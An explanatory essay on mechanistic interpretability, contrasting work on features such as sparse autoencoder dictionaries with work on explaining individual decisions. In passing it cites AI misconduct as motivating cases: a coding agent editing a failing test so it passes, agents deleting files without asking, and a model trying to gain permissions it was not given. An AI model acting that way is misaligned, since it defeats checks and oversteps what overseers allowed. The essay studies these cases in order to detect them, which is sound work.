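# Why interpretability research has favored features over decisions

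## What it means to explain a feature and to explain a decision

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and the learned parameters that produce those numbers. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the program that training produces, and nobody can simply read that program off the parameters of a large language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability, the branch that works at this level of detail, as the study of how a model computes its output.

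Someone studying a model's internals can ask which concepts it represents, such as that the text is in French or that the user is angry. Researchers call these concepts features. They can also ask why the model made a particular decision, such as why an agent deleted a file when it could have asked first. Researchers have put more work into features than into decisions, and they disagree about whether it makes sense to study features first.

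### From text to an action

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a learned vector of numbers for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 28 layers. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position.

Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

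$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, a running sum called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what layer 3 wrote is still available at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector, multiplies it by a final matrix and turns the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026). The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A command to delete a file is usually several tokens long, and each token requires its own pass through all the layers.

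### Features and the tools for studying them

Researchers usually assume that features are directions. An activation with $d$ numbers is a point in $d$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed vector $v$, also with $d$ numbers. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far the activation $h$ points along $v$. If it is high whenever the text is in French and near zero otherwise, $v$ is a candidate for a "French" feature. Besides this correlation, Barez and colleagues ask that pushing the activation along $v$ change behavior related to French. They also caution that a direction that turns refusals on and off may not be the only form in which the model represents refusing.

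Researchers shifted from studying single neurons to studying directions because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but a model can store many more than $d$ features if their directions overlap a little, which causes some interference. The usual tool for separating the overlapping directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned feature directions.

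A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations at a given layer. If it succeeds on new text, the property is decodable at that layer. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to test whether the model's behavior changes.

Patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the output of one layer with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that layer carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Both prompts are in English and state a fact about a place, so the test does not identify the parts of the model that handle those shared properties.

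### Why this and not that

A decision is the model's choice of one action or answer over others available to it, such as calling a tool, refusing a request or cheating on a test. Agents are language models that act over many steps on a website or a computer. For them, *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a decision as a policy that turns the agent's history and current observation into an action.

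Explaining a feature means saying what it stands for and when it is active. Explaining a decision is different, because someone who asks for reasons is nearly always asking why one thing happened rather than another. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of the social science, gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. The asker may want to know why she didn't leave it closed, why she didn't open the window, or why Michael didn't open the door. These questions have different answers, even though they are about the same event. Philosophers call the event the fact and the alternative the foil.

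An explanation can be right for one foil (the alternative that didn't happen) and useless for another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea, since tea would also have quenched his thirst.

The same thing happens with a coding agent that edits a failing test to make it pass. If the function was too hard to repair, that may explain why the agent edited the test instead of repairing the function. But it doesn't explain why the agent edited the test instead of reporting that it was stuck, because the difficulty was just as good a reason to report.

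Sometimes the alternative is something that really happened. For example, we might ask why the agent deleted the file today but asked for permission yesterday. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) treats this as a separate kind of question. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued in 1990, as *Explainable AI* (2017) recounts, that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases.

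### Present, used, and needed

Suppose a probe shows that an agent's activations carry the information "the user is in a hurry", and the agent then skips a confirmation step. The probe shows only that the information is present, which doesn't establish that the agent skipped the step because of it. A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that changing it changes something downstream. Explaining the decision requires a still stronger claim, that the agent would have chosen differently on this occasion without the information.

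In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) match interpretability claims to the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. In their example, if a layer's activations predict whether a model refuses, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown a causal effect on the prompts tested, but has not identified *the* refusal mechanism. A counterfactual question is about a single prompt, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its safeguards.

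Published work often blurs these two kinds of explanation. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. They describe this as a pilot study and attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

A network can contain information that it doesn't use. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studies a network that predicts the motion of a physical system. A linear probe recovers the system's energy from the network almost perfectly, yet setting the energy direction to other realistic values changed the network's next prediction no more than doing the same to a random direction. After a change to the training objective alone, the same direction did affect the prediction.

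Information that a probe can decode from a layer may not affect the output when patched there. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe can decode how expert a language model's conversation partner is from early layers, but patching that information has no effect on the output until past the midpoint of the network. Probes can also miss information that does affect the output. In the object-counting image models of *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), patching certain middle-layer activations flipped the count, although probes could recover little of the count from them.

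One natural check is to delete the information and see whether the model's behavior changes. Researchers did this in 2021 with a method called amnesic probing. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that how well a probe can decode a property does not necessarily indicate how much the task depends on it.

But deletion can miss causes, a problem philosophers knew about long before language models existed. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. It would have shattered without Suzy's rock, and it would also have shattered without Billy's. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock broke the bottle. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows this case from the philosopher Ned Hall and argues that interpretability methods have the same problem whenever they remove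 components one at a time.

### Two agents with the same features

In a constructed example, two toy agents can each carry out a request at once or stop and ask the user to confirm. Both have feature A, "the user is in a hurry", and feature B, "the action can be undone". Agent 1 acts without asking if either feature is active, while Agent 2 does so only if both are. On one occasion, both features are active in both agents, and both act without asking.

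| Active features | Agent 1 (A OR B) | Agent 2 (A AND B) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | acts | acts |
| B only (A removed) | acts | asks |
| A only (B removed) | acts | asks |
| neither | asks | asks |

The two agents look the same to a researcher who reads their features and to one who watches their behavior, but they differ in why they acted instead of asking. Agent 2 acted because the user was in a hurry and because the action could be undone, and it would have asked if either feature had been removed. Removing only one of them would not have changed what agent 1 did, so neither feature explains its action in that sense. The most one can say is that agent 1 acted because at least one of the two was active.

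This matters when the situation changes. If both agents face a hurried user and an action that cannot be undone, agent 2 stops and asks, while agent 1 goes ahead. No one could have predicted this from the original feature readings, because they did not include the rule that combines the features. Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that after researchers have worked out what each component does, they still have to work out how those roles depend on one another.

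Patching can recover the rule in a case this small if the researcher patches in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts corrupted activations into a normal run to see what breaks the behavior, from denoising, which puts normal activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it. Noising one feature at a time exposes both inputs of agent 2 and neither input of agent 1. Denoising does the opposite. Starting from the bottom row of the table, restoring A alone makes agent 1 act, while agent 2 still asks. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference to classify connections, assigning those that show up only under noising to AND gates and those that show up only under denoising to OR gates.

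The closest documented equivalent of agent 1 in language models is the backup head, an attention component that does little until someone disables the component that normally does the job, and then partly takes over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a compensation of about 70 percent, so an experimenter can still notice the drop. Mueller treats backup heads as a case where one rock arrives first and the other would have had the same effect without it. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the simultaneous case in a large language model, although looser kinds of redundancy are common.

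The number of combinations is a worse problem. A table of every combination has four rows for two features and more than a million for twenty. Mueller accepts that nobody can test them all and suggests greedy searches and a wider variety of interventions.

Mueller is nonetheless fairly unconcerned about counterfactuals in neural networks, since an experimenter can set any activation to any value and run the model again. Joshi and colleagues, who now include Mueller, are more cautious and regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision. Although rerunning the model is easy, it is much harder to know that the edit removed only "the user is in a hurry", because one direction in activation space may mix several concepts.

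### Why decisions look harder to study

Nothing in the field's stated purpose favors features. Researchers who have taken stock of mechanistic interpretability define its aim as understanding a network's decision-making process. Those who start with features anyway can appeal to three arguments about tractability:

- A decision spreads over many layers and much of the context, so there may be no one place to look for it.
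- A decision has no unit comparable to the feature, so a tool has nothing to extract in bulk and label.
- A decision comes with no answer key, since nobody has a list of a model's true reasons against which to check an explanation.

Aghzal and colleagues write that an agent's decisions are "not necessarily encoded in a single feature at a single timestep", which makes it harder to say where a decision is located. Barez and colleagues add that most current methods for tracing a computation account for a single token, whereas the behavior to be explained may run over many. Explanations of decisions also have no true labels to be checked against, but Joshi and colleagues observe that interpretability has none for concepts either. The lack of labels is therefore a reason to favor features only if the problem is worse for decisions.

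## The case for starting with features, and how it came to guide the field

Interpretability research tried to explain individual decisions before it turned to features. As larger neural networks spread in the 2010s, much of it focused on the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?", as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The usual methods scored each part of an input, such as each patch of a photograph, by how much it pushed the network toward its answer. Some of these scores were misleading, and the scores did not describe what the network did between receiving the photograph and giving its answer.

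Mechanistic interpretability developed around the question of how a network solves a whole class of problems, rather than how it makes a particular decision. This led researchers to study what many decisions have in common. For example, a neuron that detects curves helps a network recognize many kinds of object, so understanding that neuron helps explain how the network recognizes all of them.

### Three claims about image models

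In March 2020 a team at OpenAI turned this approach into a research program. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and made three claims that they labeled speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
- Weights, the learned strengths of the connections between neurons, link features into circuits that researchers can study rigorously.
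- Similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. They called this universality.

The best evidence in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" that features exist was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at its own angle. The researchers generated images that made these neurons as active as possible, and the images contained curves. When they rotated pictures of curves, one neuron's activity faded as that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They also set weights by hand, following their theory of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the original. For universality they had only anecdotal evidence, such as finding curve detectors in four different image networks.

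The program studied how networks combine features as well as which features they contain. One circuit builds a car detector out of window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part. Others implement AND, OR and XOR. The two toy agents in the previous section differed in this kind of rule, and Olah and colleagues reported that they could read such rules off the weights once they knew what the neurons stood for. They acknowledged that claims about circuits, though rigorous, cover far less than claims about the model's behavior. They thought that, with enough effort, researchers might break claims about behavior down into claims about circuits. The features-first approach to decisions depends on that being possible, which was only a hope in 2020.

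Other neurons had no single meaning. One responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight which of them matter.

### Why not start from the behavior?

By 2023 Chris Olah was working on language models at Anthropic, and superposition was a much bigger obstacle in them than it had been in image models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) argues that researchers who began with the questions they care about would find false support for whatever they already believed.

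His example is a dog-head detector. Image models do have these, and the layer just before the detector already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine those and predict dog heads very accurately, so the researcher concludes that the layer has a dog-head feature when it has only the snout, fur and eye detectors. Steering would not necessarily expose the mistake, because pushing the activations along the probe's direction also pushes the snout and fur detectors, which could well change the network's answer about dogs. Someone who suspects that an agent cheated out of frustration could make the same mistake.

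Olah proposes a foundation of small, checkable claims about features and circuits, so that researchers who doubt a larger claim can reduce it to smaller ones. He compares this to the foundations of mathematics, which most mathematicians rarely use in their daily work. But superposition hides the features in language models, so he wants to solve superposition first.

Besides this worry about self-deception, there are four arguments for the same order of work, and they do not all have the same strength.

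One argument for starting with features is that explanations need variables. To explain a computation, a researcher has to state how some quantities depend on others. Nobody could have written down "A and B" as the rule of the second toy agent without knowing what A and B were. Neurons make poor variables because they mix concepts, so on this view researchers have to recover the features before they can explain decisions. The premises seem right, but they only show that explaining a decision requires the variables on which it depended, which may be a handful out of millions. The disagreement is over whether anyone can find those few variables without first recovering all the others.

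Another argument is that networks often use concepts that people would not think to test for. Olah and colleagues did not expect InceptionV1 to contain neurons that detect fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, which seem to help it find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Sharkey and colleagues point to a small transformer that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect. If an unexpected concept drives a decision, an investigator with a list of suspected reasons will miss it, but an unsupervised method, which searches for patterns without labels, might find it.

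This is probably the hardest of the arguments to answer, but the modular addition case supports it less than it first appears to. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he found the algorithm by staring at the weights of a model that did only that task. He had chosen the behavior before he looked for the algorithm, and what he found still surprised him.

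A dictionary of features can also be reused for every later question about the same model, whereas work on one decision may not help with the next. If universality holds, some of the dictionary even carries over to other models. How useful it is depends on how complete it is. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those numbers, the dictionary covers roughly 3 percent of the concepts. If a decision depended on one of the other 97 percent, a researcher using the dictionary would find no explanation for it, or a wrong one.

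The last argument is about safety. Olah would like to be able to claim that a model will never lie, but researchers can't establish that by testing a list of behaviors. If they had a complete set of features, they could go through them one by one, which "gets at 'all model behavior' in some sense". Starting with a behavior also imposes a human way of dividing up tasks, and the network may divide them differently.

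Olah himself calls this idea vague and highly speculative. It also requires a complete or nearly complete set of features, because the lying could happen in whatever remains unexplained. Nanda once hoped for that degree of understanding. He no longer expects interpretability to give such a guarantee, and he doesn't expect any other method to give one either.

### A choice between two names

Meanwhile, researchers had explained a model's choice without extracting any features. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, November 2022) examined how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention units called heads.

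The question they asked was contrastive from the start: why Mary rather than John? They measured the choice by the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two names, which is also the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model ranked the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

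To find out how, they worked backward from the output. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's contribution, along a single path through the network, with its contribution from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the model's scores for Mary and John shrank, the head mattered on that path. After finding the heads that act directly on the output, they looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and continued backward in the same way. At each step they ran further experiments to check what the newly found heads did.

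The explanation they arrived at has three main stages:

1. Some heads detect that John occurs twice.
2. Others use this information to reduce the attention that the final heads pay to John.
3. The final heads copy the name they attend to most, which is now Mary.

To check that these final heads copy names, Wang and colleagues computed what the heads would output if they attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

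The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It includes backup heads for the copying step and heads that make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident. Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit performed as well as the whole model, whether it left anything out and whether it contained anything unnecessary. The circuit did better than a simpler one but failed the hardest of these tests. They also left the MLPs unexplained, even though the model could no longer do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer.

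This result counts against the strong version of the argument from variables. The parts in the explanation are attention heads, and no dictionary existed for the model at the time. But the explanation also refers to information such as which name occurs twice and where, so Wang and colleagues still needed variables, which they worked out by hand for one task.

The task was also convenient. The answer is one token, there are two serious candidates, and a simple procedure solves it, which is part of why the researchers chose it. Even so, each class of attention heads needed its own tracing and experiments. In 2022, analyzing a large model's decision to delete a file in the same way would have been daunting.

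Some researchers also concluded from the circuit that people should stop picking tasks. Nobody knew whether the network treated indirect object identification as a task, or whether a different set of sentences would have suggested different roles for the same heads. These researchers proposed copying data-driven fields such as genetics, which collect large datasets first and then look for hypotheses in the structure of the data.

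### The move to dictionaries

A new account of why neurons mix concepts made this look possible. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) divides the field's history into waves and credits *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, with ending the first wave. According to Sharkey, the field had known about mixed neurons for years but had made little progress on them. The 2022 paper studied superposition in depth and set off a search for a way to undo it.

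Researchers addressed superposition with sparse dictionary learning, a technique already familiar in neuroscience. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) included a note on this approach. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract interpretable features from a single-layer transformer. By 2024, Anthropic had scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet.

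By then proponents had a work plan. Researchers would first improve their dictionaries, then rewrite the network so that it computes directly on features, then group the features into circuits and automate the descriptions. Only then would they test for deception and other unsafe behavior. Some thought a community of researchers could finish the earlier stages within about two years.

By mid-2025 Sharkey, who had helped introduce feature dictionaries, thought the field was in crisis. He listed several unsolved problems, beginning with the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, and the features in large ones often break down into smaller pieces. Dictionaries had also given mixed results on practical tasks. Sharkey had moved on to decomposing a network's parameters into mechanisms, which he now considered more fundamental than features.

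Anthropic was more optimistic in 2025. Amodei wrote that its researchers had moved on from single features to the circuits that connect them. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activates a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". *Zoom In* had promised this step from features to answers five years earlier, and researchers had now taken it in a language model. Amodei also conceded that knowing the concepts and circuits would not by itself show how to make a model safer. He set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability by 2027 to where it "can reliably detect most model problems".

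In a 2026 overview, the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a field that has given up on finding one correct technique and uses many at once. Its main example is Anthropic's safety report for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's researchers used features from a sparse autoencoder to investigate why the model had tried to gain permissions it had not been given on a computer. They started with an action and used the features as one tool among several, which is nearly the reverse of the original approach of starting with features.

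### How large is the imbalance?

Sharkey's essay offers some evidence of which kinds of work the field has valued. He writes that in the years of image models, simply showing that a network contained interpretable structure was a legitimate contribution. After 2022, researchers won recognition for finding directions with a single meaning, and much further work went into fixing defects in the dictionaries, though some researchers did try them on practical tasks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes most earlier methods as decomposing a model's activations, although that concerns which numbers people studied more than which questions they asked.

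Sharkey and Goodfire both had a stake in the matter because they were promoting an alternative. Their descriptions show which approach the field favored, but not the ratio of papers or hours spent on each.

Circuit research is the obvious counterexample to the claim that the field has favored features over decisions. If a decision is any selection of one answer over another, then Wang and colleagues explained one, and so did Anthropic when it traced how a model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The many older methods that scored parts of the input also count as work on decisions. Under this broad definition, the imbalance is modest and exists mainly within mechanistic interpretability since about 2020.

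It looks much larger for the decisions that worry people about agents, where the model could have asked, stopped or reported a problem but did something else. In Wang and colleagues' task, one name is correct, and the model nearly always ranks it above the other. Their results are also averages over many sentences built from 15 templates, so they explain how the model usually makes this choice. Someone investigating why an agent deleted a file needs to explain a single action, which may have followed from hundreds of earlier steps. Circuit research has been much less useful for such cases, partly because most of its methods trace one token at a time.

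### Habits, tools and incentives

Some of the reasons for the focus on features are not technical. The field was tiny when researchers settled on that focus, and in a group that small, a few people's tastes have a lot of influence. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, guessed that the field had grown in five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Olah led interpretability work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn, and Nanda says Olah's work on image models drew him into the field.

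In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah writes that a young field gains more when researchers follow their own sense of what is interesting or beautiful than when they explicitly reason backward from safety goals. Researchers who reasoned backward from safety would have had more cause to start with harmful decisions. Olah may still be right, since young sciences have often advanced through curiosity, but the early choice of subject was not a judgment about which subject mattered most.

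Habits from neuroscience also encouraged the focus on features. Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability took nearly all of its concepts and standards from computational neuroscience, where finding a cell that responds to one famous person is a respected result. Finding an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump was respected in the same way. He also suggests that neuroscientists studied activity because they can measure a neuron's firing far more easily than a synapse's strength. Researchers who study artificial networks can read every weight exactly, but most of them still emphasized activations.

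Researchers may also have favored features because they could measure their progress. *Zoom In* observed in 2020 that the field had no shared way to evaluate its results, and it recommended small circuits partly because researchers could prove claims about them false. Researchers can report measurements for a new dictionary of features, such as how accurately it reconstructs the activations and how few features it uses. These make progress easy to report, although in 2024 people who worked on dictionaries still complained that they could not tell a good one from a bad one.

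Convenience also influences which decisions people study. Three and a half years after Wang and colleagues published their circuit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to the same task in the same small model. It gives four reasons: the answer is a single token, success is easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there are earlier findings to compare with. An agent's decision to delete a file has none of these advantages.

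The evidence on free tools and mentoring is more circumstantial. Wang and colleagues released their code, and Bricken and colleagues published their features for anyone to browse. Some of the early fixes for sparse autoencoders came through MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Fixing a defect in a dictionary is a good project for a newcomer with a few months, because the tools are available and the improvement can be measured. But these tools and projects could equally be an effect of the field's interest in features, since people build tools and projects around what they already find promising.

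Commercial and legal incentives, if anything, favor research on decisions. Amodei notes that the law requires lenders to be able to explain their mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that work. He expects Anthropic to find customers for interpretability in industries that value such explanations highly.

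## Sparse dictionary learning, and why decisions have had no comparable pipeline

Researchers build a feature dictionary by collecting a model's activations, training a sparse autoencoder on them, listing the inputs that most activate each learned direction, having a language model label those directions, and testing some of them by steering. They rarely have to decide in advance what to look for. Explaining a decision requires them to make that choice at nearly every step, which is a large part of why no similar procedure for decisions has become standard.

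### From activations to labels

To collect activations, a researcher picks a layer, runs the model on a large body of text and records the vector at every token. This takes few resources for a small model and more for a large one. *HobbyLM* (2026), an account of language models built on a hobby budget, describes a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens of web text, with the activations fed straight into training instead of saved to disk. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which came to about 33 terabytes after compression. At the speed it reports, ten machines with eight GPUs each would take six hours.

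The autoencoder has two halves. An encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $f$, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat h$. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the standard equations:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than the $d$ in $h$, perhaps tens of thousands, but nearly all of them are zero for any one activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of $f$ is how much of that direction goes into the sum. The two $b$ vectors are learned constants. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Many researchers call the learned directions latents, because nobody knows in advance whether each one matches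 a feature that the model uses.

Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make a loss as small as possible on average over all the collected activations:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the second, $S(f)$ measures how much of the dictionary the reconstruction uses, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that use is penalized. Early autoencoders used an L1 penalty, where $S(f)$ is the sum of the strengths. McDougall and colleagues use an L0 penalty, where it is the number of nonzero strengths. Neither term depends on what any latent means.

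Latents are interpreted afterward. For each one, software finds the tokens or passages that activate it most strongly. The latents in *HobbyLM* include one for music, one for the near-synonyms "ignored", "overlooked" and "neglected", and one for phrases such as "% off".

Reading such lists by hand is slow, so researchers gave the job to language models. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain single neurons in 2023, and how others soon did the same for latents. McDougall and colleagues also score the explanations. They show a language model passages that do and don't activate a latent, and ask it to write an explanation. Then they give it that explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and ask which ones activate the latent. Latents that are active less often get slightly better scores.

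The last step is to change the strength of a latent while the model runs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to push Qwen3 models toward refusing requests. Goodfire steered Kimi K2 Thinking's chain of thought as the model wrote it.

### A dictionary with three entries

A constructed example shows what the penalty does. The activations have two numbers, and the dictionary has three directions, each of length 1:

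$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = (0,\,1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

Suppose $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ stand for French, law and anger. The model processes an angry message, and the activation is $h = (3, 4)$, which equals both $5d_3$ and $3d_1 + 4d_2$. Both reconstructions have zero error, so their losses differ only in the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the L1 penalty is 5 for anger alone and 7 for French plus law, while the L0 penalty is 1 for anger alone and 2 for the pair. The loss is therefore lower for anger alone under either penalty.

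The encoder still has to find that answer. Suppose it takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 5. All three are positive because $d_3$ overlaps with the other two. Different choices of $\sigma$ deal with the overlap differently:

| Rule | Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set negatives to zero | 3, 4, 5 | (6, 8) | 25 |
| Subtract 4, then set negatives to zero | 0, 0, 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 16 |
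| TopK with K = 1 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |
| JumpReLU with threshold 4.5 | 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 |

Subtracting a constant turns off the two wrong latents but also shrinks the right one from 5 to 1. Larger encoder weights could correct this for one level of anger, but not for all levels. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets anything below it to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token.

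The L1 penalty itself causes some shrinkage. With only anger active at strength $s$, the loss is $(5-s)^2 + s$, which is smallest at $s = 4.5$, so training pushes the strength below the true value of 5. An L0 penalty is the same at 4.5 as at 5, so it doesn't have this effect. According to McDougall and colleagues, the general advantage of TopK and JumpReLU is that they separate which latents are active from how strong they are.

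None of these rules can remove the ambiguity in the activation itself. A calm French legal text with strengths 3 and 4 would produce the same vector, and it would be decoded as anger because sparse dictionary learning assumes that one cause is more likely than two.

### Why the pipeline scaled

Sparse dictionary learning needs no labels, so any text the model can read can be training data. The same loss applies at every layer of every model. A team can also estimate the size of the job in advance, because a dictionary has about $2dM$ parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the activations and $M$ is the number of latents. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, one user's set of dictionaries, has 40,960 latents for each of the model's 64 layers, where $d$ is 5,120. That makes about 420 million parameters per layer and 27 billion in total, roughly as many as the model has.

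Dictionary learning is predictable, but it takes a lot of compute and storage. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear whether the resources needed for dictionaries grow faster or slower than those needed for the models. Dictionaries that span several layers need even more, since their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes Google DeepMind as saying that its latest suite involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

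The dictionaries grew quickly. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues studied a model with one layer and 512 neurons. The follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, came out a year later and produced the more than 30 million features that Amodei reports for Claude 3 Sonnet. Also in 2024, according to Sharkey and colleagues, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

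More recent work has produced dictionaries that anyone can download. McDougall and colleagues released them for every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The smallest dictionaries have about 16,000 latents, and the largest, which cover only four layers of each model, have a million. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven variants of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. A release by He and colleagues covers three sizes of Qwen3, with separate dictionaries for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs of the two smaller ones. Goodfire had already released two dictionaries for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, described in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents and their labels, also lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, several of them by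 individual researchers.

People who build dictionaries also have metrics to improve. One is the fraction of variance in the activations that the reconstruction misses at a given number of active latents. Another is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A researcher with a new kind of autoencoder can plot either metric against sparsity, compare the curve with the old autoencoder's, and know within days whether the new one does better.

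### Different dictionaries, different features

If the dictionaries recovered the concepts a model uses, two dictionaries trained on the same model should agree. *TopK Language Models* (2025) cites Paulo and Belrose's paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, whose title is its finding. McDougall and colleagues trained some of their dictionaries from more than one random starting point so that other researchers can compare the results.

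The training text also affects what a dictionary captures, including the decision to refuse a request. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on ordinary web-style text generally have no good latent for refusing a harmful request, while dictionaries trained on chats do. McDougall and colleagues now adapt their dictionaries for chat models by training them further on those models' own responses.

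The size of a dictionary also affects which latents it contains. A small dictionary may have one latent for cats, while a larger one has separate latents for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats. Researchers call this feature splitting, and Sharkey and colleagues note that people disagree about whether it is a problem. It may be useful to a researcher who wants to know about Siamese cats. But it means that the number of latents depends on the dictionary size someone chose, so it is not a count of the model's concepts.

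Feature absorption is harder to defend. A latent for words that begin with "e" may be active on every such word except "elephant", because an elephant latent already covers that word and training favors using fewer latents. The label "begins with e" would look right on almost every example, but a researcher who saw the latent inactive on "elephant" might conclude that the model had not registered the first letter.

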